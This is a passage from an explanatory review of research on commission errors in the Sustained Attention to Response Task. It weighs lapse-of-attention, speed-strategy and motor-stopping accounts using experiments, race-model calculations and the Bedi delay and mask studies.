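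Wilson and colleagues found a within-person correlation of −0.92 between response time and commission errors, meaning that faster responses went with more errors. They calculated it by pooling each student's averages for the four tasks after converting them to a common scale. Changing the go share had already made everyone faster and more error-prone from one task to the next. Two measures that respond to the same manipulation will correlate strongly even if neither affects the other. The correlation is therefore very weak evidence of what happens when a person speeds up within one task.

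The same problem affects the within-person correlation of 0.30 between errors and thoughts about the task, which Wilson and colleagues attribute to the share of go trials affecting both. Calculated from their published figures, the correlation after controlling for response time is about 0.07, which is close to zero.

Comparing different people at the same go share avoids this problem. Within the four tasks, in order of increasing go share, the correlations between response time and errors were −0.48, −0.61, −0.76 and −0.64, so faster people made more errors in every task. This is good evidence that speed and errors are related, but it doesn't show that the faster people chose to be fast.

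Averaged over the four tasks, students who thought more about the task made fewer commission errors (−0.40) and fewer omissions (−0.44), as we would expect if lapses cause errors. But students who reported more unrelated thoughts also tended to make fewer commission errors (−0.36, not significant), the opposite of what we would expect if mind-wandering caused them. With 28 people, neither result is strong evidence. The experiment is better evidence against the claim that daydreaming explains the effect of the share of go trials than against the broader claim that some errors come from lapses.

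### Asking people to be accurate

Changing the instructions tests more directly whether people can control their errors. Seli, Cheyne and Smilek (2012), in *Attention failures versus misplaced diligence*, compared instructions that stressed both speed and accuracy with instructions that stressed only accuracy. People made fewer errors under the accuracy-only instructions, and their go response times changed. According to Bedi, they became slower. "Misplaced diligence" refers to making errors because one is trying to be as quick as the experimenter asked.

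This is better evidence than a correlation between speed and errors, because the researchers changed the instructions and the errors changed with them. *A methodological note on evaluating performance in a sustained-attention-to-response task* reports a similar effect from slowing people down in another way. Delaying the press to about 800 milliseconds after the digit appeared substantially reduced commission errors. So at least some errors under the standard instructions must be avoidable. But an instruction to be accurate might also make people concentrate harder, so part of the improvement might come from fewer lapses.

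Seli, Cheyne and Smilek found that errors went with unusually slow go responses as well as unusually fast ones, and they did not attribute all errors to speed. If people were only trading accuracy for speed, the slowest responses should have gone with the fewest errors. This pattern fits better with attention that comes and goes. The researchers also played sounds during the task to alert people, but contrary to earlier reports, the sounds increased errors and made response times more variable. This result is hard to explain by lapses of attention, since an alert should restore attention, but the speed account doesn't obviously explain it either. The sounds may have distracted people.

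Bedi describes two further results from William Helton's research that fit the speed account. In one experiment, people doing a SART with letters changed speed over the course of the task and made fewer errors when they were slower. There was no comparable change in a rare-press task with the same letters. Helton took this as a sign that people had deliberately slowed down to control their errors. In another experiment, Helton, Head and Russell gave people reliable warnings in some runs and unreliable or no warnings in others. People missed more go trials with the reliable warnings. Useful warnings should have reduced omissions if these were simply lapses, so Helton and colleagues suggest that people sometimes skip a press on purpose, to rest briefly and regain control of their pressing. The explanation is ingenious, but we can't tell from a skipped press whether the person meant to skip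 it.

Dang, Figueroa and Helton state this conclusion in the title of their 2018 paper, *You are measuring the decision to be fast, not inattention*. Bedi and colleagues list it among the explanations of SART errors that do not require people to be unaware of the digit. If Dang and colleagues are right, researchers who use the SART to compare groups may be comparing how much each group cares about speed. Older people, for example, usually respond more slowly in the SART and make fewer commission errors. *Age differences in motivation drive performance* suggests that they may be taking longer over each digit to make up for slower processing, or may just prefer to be careful. Neither explanation implies that older people have better sustained attention.

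The title still claims more than the evidence on instructions supports. That evidence shows that a decision about speed can change the number of errors, but not that inattention contributes nothing. The slow responses that went with errors suggest that it does contribute. In their 2013 paper, Seli and colleagues take a middle position. They accept that speed distorts raw error counts and propose correcting for it, as with the 108 students, even in studies already published.

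Whether that correction is fair depends on why people press fast, which is the point in dispute. On the lapse view, people press faster because their attention has drifted. If so, correcting for speed removes part of the inattention the researcher wanted to measure. If people press fast for other reasons, a researcher who leaves the scores uncorrected counts haste as inattention. Researchers can't tell which is true from a correlation between speed and errors.

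### Whether anyone decides to go fast

People may trade accuracy for speed without consciously deciding that a few errors don't matter, even though "choice" and "strategy" suggest such a decision. In Peebles and Bothell's model, the utilities change automatically after each success or failure, and the simulated participant never consciously compares the strategies. A person could learn to press early in the same way without being able to report it. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) reviews research showing that animals from insects to primates trade accuracy for speed, and insects presumably do this without reasoning about the consequences of mistakes.

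People make fewer errors when an experimenter asks them to be accurate, so they have some control, but that doesn't mean they had previously decided to be fast. Most people can breathe more slowly if asked, and it would be odd to say that they had chosen their earlier rate. Wilson and colleagues' questionnaire doesn't help much to settle whether people choose their speed, because a person can think about the task a great deal without deciding how fast to respond.

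Bedi and colleagues write of response bias rather than choice. They suggest that people become "trigger happy" after a long run of go trials, needing very little evidence before they press. This bias could come from a decision, from learning or from a movement that has already begun. "Response bias" is therefore a safer term than "strategy", but it explains less.

The less deliberate the choice of speed is, the harder it is to distinguish the speed account from the executive-control version of the lapse view. Wilson and colleagues allow that sustained attention may play a part in the SART, because people need some control over their behaviour to keep to a strategy. Someone might mean to check every digit and do so for a while, then slip back into clicking after twenty go trials in a row. This behaviour fits both the two-strategy model, in which clicking has become more attractive because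 it keeps working, and the explanation McVay and Kane would give, that the person has stopped keeping the goal of withholding in mind.

Fining people for each wrong press would help show which errors come from a deliberate preference for speed. If the fine was clearly worth more to people than the time saved, those errors should nearly disappear. Any remaining errors would have to come from something people could not simply decide to stop doing, such as a lapse or a finger that was already moving.

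## The view that errors are failures to stop a prepared movement

On a third view, most errors occur when people are paying adequate attention to the task but fail to stop a fast, prepotent movement that has already started. A person may be watching the screen, want to be accurate and recognise the 3, but still be unable to stop the press in time. Seli (2016) calls this the motor decoupling account in *The Attention-Lapse and Motor Decoupling accounts of SART performance*.

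On the stopping account, a person who presses for a 3 does read the digit, but not quickly enough to stop the press, whereas in Peebles and Bothell's two-strategy model the person presses without reading it first. Bedi and colleagues note that, on accounts like the stopping one, people often realise they are making the error while they are making it. Both accounts predict fewer errors when people press later, so error counts alone can't distinguish them.

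### A race between pressing and stopping

Logan and Cowan published the standard model of such failures in 1984 to explain the stop-signal task. In this task, people press a key when, say, a shape appears, but on some trials a tone follows, which means they should not press. In the model, the shape starts a go process and the tone starts a stop process, and the person presses if the go process finishes first. Both processes vary in speed from trial to trial, so someone who tries equally hard to stop every time will still fail on some trials.

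The SART has no stop tone, so the model has to be adapted. Almost every digit calls for a press, so the appearance of any digit can start the go process. But a person can start to stop only after identifying the digit as a 3. In stop-signal experiments, healthy young adults usually need a little over 200 milliseconds to stop. If identifying the digit takes another 150, they would need about 360 milliseconds from when it appears. Robertson and colleagues' healthy controls averaged 328 milliseconds per press just before an error. At that speed, they would press before they could stop.

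Suppose the two finishing times are independent and normally distributed. Let the go process finish after μ<sub>G</sub> milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of σ<sub>G</sub>, and let identification and stopping together finish after μ<sub>S</sub>, with a standard deviation of σ<sub>S</sub>. The chance of a commission error is then

$$P(\text{error}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_S - \mu_G}{\sqrt{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_S^2}}\right)$$

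where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. The table uses invented averages, with standard deviations of 60 milliseconds for going and 40 for stopping.

| Imagined person | Go finishes | Stop finishes | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 380 ms | 360 ms | 39% |
| Presses 100 ms later | 480 ms | 360 ms | 5% |
| Identifies the digit 100 ms later | 380 ms | 460 ms | 87% |
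| Does both 100 ms later | 480 ms | 460 ms | 39% |

On average, the typical person stops 20 milliseconds before they would have pressed, but they still make an error on two no-go trials in five. They can make these errors without being careless, because the go process sometimes happens to be quick or the stop process slow. If they press a tenth of a second later, nearly all the errors disappear. But pressing later helps only if stopping doesn't slow down as well, so a tired person who is slower at everything, like the one in the last row, gains nothing from it.

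The third row shows how poor attention could cause errors within the race. An inattentive person may identify the 3 late, and the error is then both a lapse and a failure to stop. Seli describes the two accounts as "not mutually exclusive" in the title of his paper. In a complete lapse, however, the person never identifies the digit and so never starts to stop. If that happened on one no-go trial in ten, the person in the second row would make errors on about 14% of no-go trials instead of 5%. Pressing even later could not bring the figure below 10% unless the extra time let their attention return.

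The model also predicts that wrong presses are faster than correct ones, because the go process wins mostly when it is quick. With the typical person's numbers, the predicted averages are 331 milliseconds for wrong presses and 380 for correct ones. People do usually press faster when they are wrong in go/no-go tasks, but the two-strategy model predicts this too.

Independence is a more doubtful assumption in the SART than in a task with a separate tone, because the same digit triggers both processes. If they tended to run late on the same trials, with a correlation of 0.5, the first two rows would become 35% and 1%, but the pattern would stay the same. Another simplification is that nothing restrains the press until the person recognises the 3. In *Motor Preparation for Action Inhibition*, Ficarella and Battelli (2019) review experiments that stimulated the brain with single magnetic pulses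 during go/no-go tasks. They write that planning an action also activates inhibitory mechanisms that keep it from being released too early. A person waiting for the next digit may therefore be preparing the press and holding it back at the same time.

### How rarity and pace prepare the press

Stopping can only fail if there is a movement to stop. A stop-signal task ensures this by giving the stop signal after the go signal. A go/no-go task has only one signal per trial, so a person who sees the no-go signal may never have begun to move. Wessel (2018), in *Prepotent motor activity and inhibitory control demands*, found that about 40% of published go/no-go studies used equal numbers of go and no-go trials, and about 20% left more than four seconds between stimuli. He doubted that people in such tasks prepare the movement strongly enough to need to stop it.

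To find out, he recorded electrical activity from the scalp while people did four go/no-go tasks that differed in how rare the no-go trials were and how long each trial lasted. He measured the lateralized readiness potential, a voltage difference between the two sides of the head that grows as a person gets ready to move one hand. On no-go trials where people correctly did nothing, it appeared reliably only in the fast tasks with rare no-go trials.

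Wessel then used a stop-signal task to identify the brain activity that accompanies stopping, and looked for the same activity in the go/no-go tasks. It was 75% smaller in the slow tasks with equal numbers of go and no-go trials than in the fast tasks with rare no-go trials. The SART is also fast and has rare no-go trials. Within tasks, the activity was larger on trials where people had prepared the movement more strongly.

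This is good evidence that people in such tasks begin to prepare a press and then stop it. It also counts against a simple reading of the two-strategy model, in which people who correctly withhold have checked the digit before doing anything and so should have no press to stop. The model could still hold if people ready the finger in advance and check the digit before pressing. Wessel measured trials on which people successfully withheld, so his results don't show that failing to stop a press causes the errors.

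In *Go-stimuli probability influences response bias in the sustained attention to response task*, Bedi, Russell and Helton (2022) varied only the share of go trials, randomly assigning 406 people to one of ten shares between 50% and 100%. As the share rose, people pressed faster on both go and no-go trials and made more commission errors, much as in Wilson and colleagues' experiment. They also missed fewer go trials, which Wilson and colleagues had not reliably found with 28 students.

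The fall in omissions counts against the idea that constant pressing makes people drift away from the task, because people who had drifted far enough to stop responding would miss more go trials. Milder inattention remains possible, since people who stop reading the digits but keep tapping would make few omissions. In the race model, a readier press finishes sooner on every trial, so it prevents some omissions and causes more commission errors. Bedi and colleagues describe the same pattern as a shift in the criterion. The experiment can't show whether the press was readier because people chose to hurry or because they had repeated it so often.

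The evidence on pace alone is thinner. Rivas-Vidal, Calvo Cordoba and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiating linked cognitive states under task demand and sleep restriction*, gave 40 adults, mostly firefighters, police officers and soldiers, easy and hard versions of three tasks, including the SART. The versions differed in features such as how long stimuli stayed on screen and the time between them. People performed worse on the hard versions across the tasks. In a second study, the researchers woke 27 people after about two hours' sleep. They reported more drowsiness and mind-wandering, but their performance changed less, by an amount that depended on the task. This suggests that a demanding task can impair performance more than mind-wandering does, but the hard versions changed several things at once, and nobody can say how much extra difficulty is equivalent to a night of lost sleep.

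### Sudden and brief digits

The way a digit appears also affects how people respond. A sudden flash attracts attention even when a person is trying to ignore it, and in the SART a flash nearly always means "press". Robison (2022), in *Abrupt vs. gradual visual onsets in go/no-go sustained attention tasks*, tested whether this contributes to errors. In an online SART of 720 trials, some people saw digits that appeared abruptly and vanished after 300 milliseconds. Others saw digits that faded in over 400 milliseconds, stayed for 400 and faded out over 400. Every trial lasted 1.2 seconds.

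In estimates calculated from Robison's statistical model, people pressed on about 59% of no-go trials when digits appeared suddenly and 43% when they appeared gradually. Their go responses averaged about 371 milliseconds with sudden digits and 422 with gradual ones. The two groups missed similar numbers of go trials and had equally variable response times, so Robison concluded that sudden digits made people faster and less accurate but not less attentive.

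According to the race model, people make more errors with sudden digits because they can detect a digit before they have time to read it, and detection is enough to start the press. When a digit appears gradually, there is less of a gap between noticing it and identifying it. But this explanation looks incomplete given Robison's next experiment, which kept the sudden onset but left the digit on screen for a full second. People then pressed on about 40% of no-go trials, compared with 41% for gradual digits, so the extra errors had disappeared.

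The brief and the long digit looked the same for the first 300 milliseconds, so the difference must depend on the digit's disappearance or on what people had come to expect after many such trials. Perhaps seeing digits vanish makes people feel they need to hurry, even though they have the whole 1.2 seconds to respond. Robison suggests that brief, sudden digits lead people to respond in a fast, error-prone way, and may also encourage them to press in a rhythm. If so, some of the preparation happens before the digit appears and carries over from one trial to the next.

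Photographs gave similar results. People had to press for city scenes and withhold the press for rural ones. They pressed on about 66% of no-go trials when the pictures were sudden and brief, compared with 34% when the pictures faded in and out. When the pictures were shown for longer, the difference was again negligible. The brief photographs also made response times more variable, perhaps because people found them harder to recognise, so this comparison isolates the effect of the movement less well.

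Robison's data also count against explaining every error by a fast press. His digit task lasted more than 14 minutes, and he divided it into five blocks. Commission errors rose by about four percentage points from each block to the next, but presses became about nine milliseconds slower. In the race model, slower pressing should reduce errors unless stopping slows down even more or sometimes fails to start. People also missed more go trials and responded more variably as the task went on. All of this looks like declining attention. A few very late presses could have raised the average while most remained fast, but that would also suggest fluctuating attention.

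Robison describes an experiment by Jun and Lee (2021), who varied how suddenly the pictures appeared and the share of go trials. People were more inclined to press when the pictures appeared suddenly and when 90% of them called for a press. Jun and Lee also gave the same people a stop-signal task. Those who could stop more quickly tended to be better at telling go pictures from no-go pictures, whether the pictures appeared suddenly or gradually. This helps fill a gap left by Robertson and colleagues, whose Stroop and card-sorting tests didn't require anyone to stop a movement. But a person whose attention drifts will probably do badly on the stop-signal task too, so the correlation doesn't show that poor stopping causes the errors.

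### Making the movement longer

If errors occur because people run out of time to stop, a longer movement should reduce them. *Prolonging the response movement inhibits the feed-forward motor program* (2018) tested this by comparing a SART in which people responded by moving a mouse cursor to the stimulus with one that did not require this extra movement. The stimuli were either close or far away.

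People made fewer commission errors when they had to move the mouse, and fewer still when they had to move it further. In the race, the go process finishes only when the cursor arrives, so a longer movement gives the person more time to recognise the no-go stimulus and stop partway. A key press ends almost as soon as it begins, which leaves little time to stop it. The title's "feed-forward motor program" is a movement that the brain prepares in advance and then runs without waiting for feedback.

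In questionnaires, people also reported that moving the mouse was more demanding physically, but they didn't report that it was more demanding mentally, and they reported about as many thoughts unrelated to the task. The researchers concluded that the longer movement gave people more time to stop and did not make them concentrate harder. The questionnaires are weaker evidence than the errors, because people may not notice small changes in their own concentration. Moving to a stimulus also requires looking at where it is, which could hold attention. The comparison between distances partly answers this objection, since people had to aim the cursor whether the distance was short or long.

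Head and Helton had already run an experiment similar to this one, reporting in 2013 that people made fewer errors when they had to select each stimulus by hand. Bedi and colleagues cite both studies, along with others that delayed the press, as repeated demonstrations that slowing the response improves performance.

A longer movement also changes what counts as an error. Someone who starts towards a no-go stimulus and turns back has made no commission error, although with a key they would already have pressed. The number of false starts could therefore be the same in both versions. Recording the path of the cursor would show how often people set off towards the no-go stimulus and then stopped or turned back. If they often did, they must have recognised the stimulus after they began to move, which would be close to direct evidence for the race. If they nearly always stayed still, the longer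 movement would more likely be working by making them wait and check.

### Friendly fire

Soldiers, police officers and hunters sometimes shoot people they did not mean to, and some researchers think the SART can help explain why. Bedi and colleagues compare the SART to suddenly meeting a friend when expecting an enemy, with a practised response ready. They begin their article with an American soldier's story from the Second World War. Cut off from his battalion, he saw a figure in dark woods carrying what looked like a German weapon. He called "halt", the weapon swung up, and he fired, killing another American.

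The story doesn't fit the stopping account very well. The soldier fired because he thought the man was German, so he had no reason to stop until it was too late. Stopping faster would not have saved the man, though better light might have. The SART is a better comparison for cases in which the shooter recognises a friend while already pulling the trigger.

*Friendly fire and the sustained attention to response task*, by Wilson, Head and colleagues (2015), brought the comparison closer to real shooting. People carried simulated guns and confronted research assistants who played friends or foes. They shot more friends when most of the people they met were foes, and those who shot foes faster also shot more friends. Both results match the SART and show that the pattern isn't limited to pressing keys in response to digits. But the samples were very small, and someone who expects a foe may also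 be more likely to mistake a friend for one. The researchers would need to know what people saw, as well as whom they shot, to tell a failure to stop from a mistaken identification.

Head and colleagues reported in *Prior mental fatigue impairs marksmanship decision performance* (2017) that soldiers made more wrong decisions about whether to shoot after a mentally tiring task, though their aim was no worse. Deciding whether to fire can therefore suffer separately from shooting skill, but fatigue could have weakened attention, slowed stopping or done both.

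Giving the same people the SART and a realistic shooting test could show whether those who press for the 3 also shoot when they shouldn't. *The effect of transcutaneous auricular vagus nerve stimulation* (Passi, Närväinen and colleagues, 2026) came close to doing this. Its 48 conscripts took the SART and indoor and outdoor marksmanship tests before and after a night without sleep. But the article omits the marksmanship results, so its use of commission errors to represent decisions about shooting still rests on the resemblance between the two.

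### A prepared response is not yet a habit

Researchers often call pressing in the SART habitual. Robison, for example, writes that the go response "becomes habitual" and that people must override it when a no-go trial occurs. This is reasonable in everyday speech, but many psychologists use "habit" more strictly, to mean a response that a familiar cue has come to trigger through long repetition, even when the person no longer wants the outcome.

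The usual test, called outcome devaluation, comes from research on animals. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unattractive, for example by letting the rat eat as much as it wants. If the rat stops pressing, it was pressing to get the food. If it keeps pressing, as rats often do after enough training, the lever itself has come to trigger the press.

A prepotent response needs much less repetition. Manly and colleagues' volunteers made nearly as many errors in short blocks with rests between them as in long runs. Each short block took less than a minute, so the press must become hard to withhold very quickly, or become hard to withhold again quickly after a rest. The instructions probably explain much of this, because a person who knows that nearly every digit requires a press can get ready before seeing the first one.

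Researchers have found it difficult to produce habits in people. In 2018, de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to show that long training makes people's responses less sensitive to whether they still want the outcome. They used several versions of the devaluation test, and two of the attempts were replications of the only published experiment that had found the effect in people. The tests may have been poor at detecting habits, or the training may have been too short compared with years of doing something every day, so these failures don't show that people don't form habits. But they make it unlikely that a few minutes of pressing a key would be enough to form one.

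Hardwick and colleagues (2019) found one reason why such tests might miss a habit. People practised pressing a particular key for each symbol for four days, and then the researchers changed some of the pairings. People learned the new pairings easily and could follow them when they had enough time, but they often pressed the old key when they had to respond about 300 to 600 milliseconds after the symbol appeared. The researchers proposed that a habitual cue makes a person prepare a response but not necessarily carry it out. With more time, the person can replace it with the response they want.

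This makes habits closely resemble the race model. In both cases, one response is ready early and the correct one arrives later, so people make an error if they act too soon. SART presses tend to come near the beginning of the time range in which Hardwick and colleagues saw old responses return, so the task is fast enough to reveal a habit if people have one. But an error under time pressure doesn't prove that they do, because a response prepared only a minute earlier can also come out before the correct one.

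Ceceli and colleagues (2020) studied a habit that people had learned outside the laboratory. In their go/no-go task, green usually meant press and red meant don't press, as at traffic lights. When the researchers reversed this rule, people had trouble responding correctly to the familiar colours. They adapted better to a reversal when they had only just learned what the colours meant. Performance feedback combined with money helped people overcome the old response. A go/no-go task can therefore reveal a habit, but this one came from years of experience rather than from the task.

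The standard SART doesn't meet either part of the strict definition. Its four minutes are too short to count as long repetition, and the 3 has never been a cue for pressing. Participants are told from the start not to press for it, so they can't have formed a habit of doing so, except perhaps through their own mistakes. At most, they could have a habit of pressing whenever something appears in the middle of the screen. Some of that habit might come from everyday life, where people often click on whatever pops up, but the SART can't measure how much.

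Pressing for a 3 also does not meet the devaluation test for habit, in which a person keeps making a response after it stops being worthwhile, because pressing for the 3 was never worthwhile. A proper test would let people practise pressing for every digit except 3 and then tell them, for example, that each press for a 7 would now cost them money. If they still pressed for the 7 more often than people who had not practised, that would look like a habit.

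The limited evidence suggests that the press depends on the current task. When Manly and colleagues made the no-go digit more common, the same people made far fewer errors. A strong habit should have weakened more slowly. The comparison is indirect, however, because the extra no-go digits also reminded people of the rule.

The outcome might be different after months of practice. People could do the SART every day with 3 as the no-go digit, then switch to a version in which they press for 3 and withhold for 7. If they pressed for the 7 more often than beginners did, practice would have tied the press to that digit. The test should include a slow version as well as a fast one, because people might follow the new rule perfectly when they have time but go back to the old response when they hurry.

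## Whether people register the no-go digit before they press

The three views differ on whether a person has identified the 3 by the time they press. On one view, their attention has left the display, which is called perceptual decoupling, so they may be looking at the digit but don't identify it in time. On the other two, they do identify it, but they have already committed to a fast press or can't stop the finger soon enough.

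Only some versions of the lapse view require people to miss the digit. Bedi points out in *Perceptual or Motor Decoupling* (2018) that Robertson and colleagues thought attention drifted away from people's own responses, while mind-wandering researchers think it drifts away from the display. In McVay and Kane's version, someone could recognise the 3 and press anyway because the goal of withholding had faded. Evidence that people identify the digit before they press would count mainly against the view that attention drifts away from the display.

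### Noticing an error afterwards

The finding that people noticed 99.1% of their errors comes from a 2005 study by McAvinue and colleagues. Bedi gives the figure as over 99% in one place and 99.9% in another. Even at 99.1%, if people made ten errors each, only about one person in eleven would fail to notice at least one.

Bedi argues that people can know they pressed wrongly only if they identified the 3 and compared it with what they did, which seems unlikely if their minds were elsewhere. Such high awareness of errors also fits poorly with the suggestion by Smallwood and colleagues in 2004 that people who have "zoned out" may fail to detect their errors.

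Noticing an error afterwards doesn't show that the person had identified the digit before pressing. In the standard task the digit stays on screen for 250 milliseconds, and a wrong press often comes about 300 milliseconds after the digit appears. Someone could start reading the digit at 200 milliseconds, press at 300 and realise at 450 that it was a 3. The press might also bring their attention back. Peebles and Bothell's two-strategy model is just as compatible with high awareness of errors, since a person can click first and see what the digit was a moment later.

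Something similar happens when people search a display for a rare target. Bedi describes a 2007 experiment by Fleck and Mitroff in which targets were present on 10% of trials. When people could correct a response immediately, they missed half as many targets. They had evidently seen some of the targets they first missed, but responded before using what they saw.

High awareness of errors limits how long or deep the lapses can be. Someone who was lost in thought for several seconds should sometimes press for a 3 and never know it. Noticing errors also seems to need attention. *Cognitive control of conscious error awareness* describes earlier findings that people with moderate to severe brain injuries are less aware of their errors than healthy controls and do worse on tests of sustained attention. If lapses cause most errors in healthy people, the lapses must usually end at about the time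 of the press.

Head and Helton reported in 2013 that people in their laboratory often remembered being fully aware of an error while they were making it, yet unable to stop their hand. This is closer to the evidence we need, but people may not reliably remember whether they recognised a digit just before or just after a press.

### Making people press later

Researchers can also test the timing by delaying the press. If people identify the 3 slightly too late, they should make fewer errors when they press later. In 2000, Manly and colleagues tested this by having people press in time with a metronome. *A methodological note on evaluating performance in a sustained-attention-to-response task* used the same method in 2013 and found that commission errors depended systematically on the delay. According to Bedi, errors fell from 15% to 5% when the tone moved from 600 to 800 milliseconds after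 the digit.

Neither experiment found fewer errors when the tone came 400 milliseconds or less after the digit. In the 2013 experiment, people with a 400-millisecond tone pressed after less than 350 milliseconds on average, hardly later than usual, which makes the result less surprising. Comparing several experiments, Bedi concluded that errors fall only when people's average go response takes more than 500 milliseconds, or at least 100 milliseconds longer than without a delay.

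The metronome experiments don't show that people identified the 3 as soon as it appeared. Someone whose attention had wandered might notice the digit only after 200 milliseconds, while it was still visible. That would be too late to prevent a press at 300 milliseconds, but early enough to prevent one at 800. Pressing in time with a tone might also hold people's attention better than the ordinary task does. Noticing the digit late could also explain the results of *Prolonging the response movement inhibits the feed-forward motor program*, which delayed the response with a longer mouse movement.

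### Digits too brief for a second look

Bedi, Russell and Helton (2024) addressed this objection in *Perceptual decoupling or trigger happiness* by combining delays with much briefer digits. People can identify a digit shown for only about 50 milliseconds. If their attention is elsewhere during that time, the digit is gone before they can look again, so waiting should not help them.

Bedi's 2018 thesis describes what appear to be the same two experiments in more detail. In the first, 60 students did a standard SART, a version with 70-millisecond digits, or a version that also made them wait to press until the mask turned bold, 250 milliseconds after the digit appeared. Shortening the digit alone made almost no difference, and people still pressed on about 40% of no-go trials. Adding the delay reduced this to 26%, although the 95% confidence interval for the reduction was wide, from 0.5 to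 26 percentage points.

In the second experiment, 99 students saw digits for 50 milliseconds each, with either no delay or a delay of 150, 250, 450 or 650 milliseconds. The 150-millisecond delay didn't detectably reduce errors. The 250-millisecond delay reduced them to about 21%, and longer delays didn't reduce them further. In a separate test with no time pressure, nearly everyone could identify the brief digits.

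Bedi takes both results as evidence against perceptual decoupling. If the usual 250 milliseconds allow attention to return in time, showing the digits more briefly should produce more errors, but it didn't. This part of the argument is weak because, without a delay, people press so soon that attention returning after 200 milliseconds would rarely stop them, however long the digit stayed on screen. A better comparison would add a group with 250-millisecond digits and the same delay, which none of these experiments included. If that group made far fewer errors than the group with brief digits, attention probably does return.

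The second result is stronger. People made fewer errors with a delay even though they couldn't look at the digit again, so on some trials they must have had the information they needed and pressed too soon to use it. This holds only if the delay didn't also make people more attentive, which it may have. Waiting for the mask to change gives people a reason to watch the screen. Bedi also notes that the cue doubles the number of changes they see. Only about 45% of these changes are a correct signal to press, compared with 89% in the ordinary task, so people may become more careful about responding.

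The analysis also excluded people who missed at least a quarter of the go digits or did badly on the identification test. This removed 12 of the 99 students in the second experiment. The exclusion is sensible if they weren't doing the task properly, but it may also have removed some of the people most prone to lapses.

### The experiment with a patterned mask

Waiting could still have helped an inattentive person, because people can briefly retain a visual impression of a digit after it disappears and might read the digit from that. Bedi and colleagues therefore kept the 50-millisecond digits but replaced the ring and cross with the digit-like lines described earlier, which hide any of the nine digits when laid over it.

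Of the 78 participants, 41 did the standard format and 37 the reversed one. In each format, about half could press at once. The others had to wait until the lines of the mask became thinner, 450 milliseconds after the digit appeared. The researchers excluded one person from each delayed group for missing too many go trials. The delay made go responses much slower, as intended.

The delay reduced commission errors from 38% to 26% in the standard format, while errors stayed below 1% in the reversed format. In the standard format, the delay clearly changed the criterion, c, making people less ready to press. It didn't detectably change c in the reversed format, or sensitivity, d′, in either format.

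Bedi's thesis reports a similar comparison with 39 students whose age range and average age match those in the published article. Some or all of them may be the same people, so the two can't be counted as independent evidence.

Bedi and colleagues also compare error rates on the 3 between the standard and reversed tasks. Without a delay, people doing the reversed task failed to press for the 3 on about 6% of trials, and people doing the standard task wrongly pressed for it 6.6 times as often. When both groups had to wait, the standard group's error rate was 4.3 times the reversed group's. If people had simply failed to see the 3, the two groups' error rates should have been similar.

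Bedi and colleagues doubt one possible defence of the lapse view, that constant pressing makes people inattentive and waiting for a rare digit doesn't. The standard task requires a response to nearly every digit, so people can't stop watching for long without missing presses. In the reversed task, they could ignore most of the digits and still be right. But people doing the standard task can keep pressing in time without reading the digits.

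Another problem with the comparison is that recognising a digit late can cause an error under only one of the rules. Suppose someone's attention wanders slightly and they take an extra 150 milliseconds to recognise a 3. In the reversed task they still respond correctly, just a little late, but in the standard task they have probably already pressed. The 6% therefore shows roughly how often people in the reversed task missed the 3 completely, but not how often they were slow to recognise it.

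### What the unchanged sensitivity means

The unchanged d′ is important to the case against perceptual decoupling, because if the delay had given people's attention time to return, they should have become better at telling a 3 from the other digits. But the evidence that d′ stayed the same in the standard format is weak. Bedi and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 2.86, meaning that the result was 2.86 times as probable if the delay had no effect on d′ as it was under the alternative they tested. Someone who initially gave each possibility a 50% chance should now give "no effect" about 74%. With around 20 people in each group, the real difference would have to be about 0.9 standard deviations for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

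For c, the Bayes factor was about 40,000 in favour of a change. There is little doubt that people became less ready to press.

A simple example shows why it matters whether d′ stayed the same. Suppose people always respond correctly when they are paying attention, but their attention wanders on 40% of trials, and on those trials they nearly always press. The table compares two ways a delay could reduce their commission errors from 38% to 26%.

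| Imagined group | Attention away | Presses when away | Commission errors | Omissions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 40% | 95% | 38% | 2% | 2.36 |
| Delay prevents some lapses | 27% | 95% | 26% | 1% | 2.87 |
| Delay makes people press less during lapses | 40% | 65% | 26% | 14% | 1.72 |

The last row looks unlikely because it involves too many omissions. In Bedi's thesis, people who saw digits for 50 milliseconds missed about 5% of go trials without a delay, and adding a delay made no detectable difference. The middle row is harder to rule out. If the delay kept people more attentive, d′ should have risen by about half a point, and a Bayes factor of 2.86 isn't strong enough evidence to exclude that rise.

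An unchanged d′ would also count against the stopping account. Giving people more time to stop should make them better at withholding for the 3 without making them worse at pressing for the other digits. In the race example from the previous section, pressing 100 milliseconds later reduced commission errors from 39% to 5%, which would raise d′ by about 1.4 if people missed no more go trials than before. So if the delay had no effect on d′, that supports a shift in bias more than it supports the idea that people now stop in time.

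Bedi and colleagues also attributed the effect of changing the share of go trials to response bias. But bias can't fully explain the mask experiment, because a change in bias alone should leave d′ the same in both formats, and d′ was much higher in the reversed one. The digits were identical, so d′ doesn't only measure how well people could see them. In the standard format, people must sometimes have pressed in a way that didn't depend properly on the digit. They may have been inattentive, clicked without checking or failed to stop in time, any of which would lower d′.

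### The errors that remain after a delay

The delay in the mask experiment removed about a third of commission errors. The remaining two-thirds are hard to explain by lack of time alone, because participants had been told to wait for 450 milliseconds, and identifying the digit and stopping the press should take roughly 360 by the estimate used earlier.

In Bedi's experiment with different delays, when people had to wait 650 milliseconds, their wrong presses were most common at two times. The first was 100 to 199 milliseconds after the digit appeared, which is too early for them to have read it. The second was 800 to 999 milliseconds after it appeared, soon after the mask had changed.

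Bedi suggests that people who made the later errors had resisted pressing for the digit but then responded to the change in the mask. They hadn't responded to the digit, so the errors didn't come from running out of time to stop that response. Someone who had missed the digit entirely, or who had seen the 3 but lost track of what to do about it, would probably also press when the mask changed, since that change is a signal to press on most trials. These late errors are some of the best evidence for lapses in Bedi's data, although they don't show which kind of lapse occurred.

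Errors fell to 5% in the metronome experiment and, Bedi says, to as low as 2% in experiments with longer movements. He argues from this that perceptual decoupling may have occurred on as few as 2 to 5% of no-go trials in those experiments. But these experiments used longer displays, so people whose attention had wandered might have recovered in time, and their attention could have wandered much more often than they made errors.

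### Taking in a digit without attending to it

Another experiment in Bedi's thesis tests more directly whether the digits influence a press before people make it. Most of the 520 students saw a row of five digits for 250 milliseconds. They had to press if the middle digit was below 5 and withhold if it was above 5. The outer digits called for either the same response as the middle one or the opposite response. In 44244, for example, all five digits call for a press, while in 66266 the middle digit calls for a press and the outer digits call for withholding.

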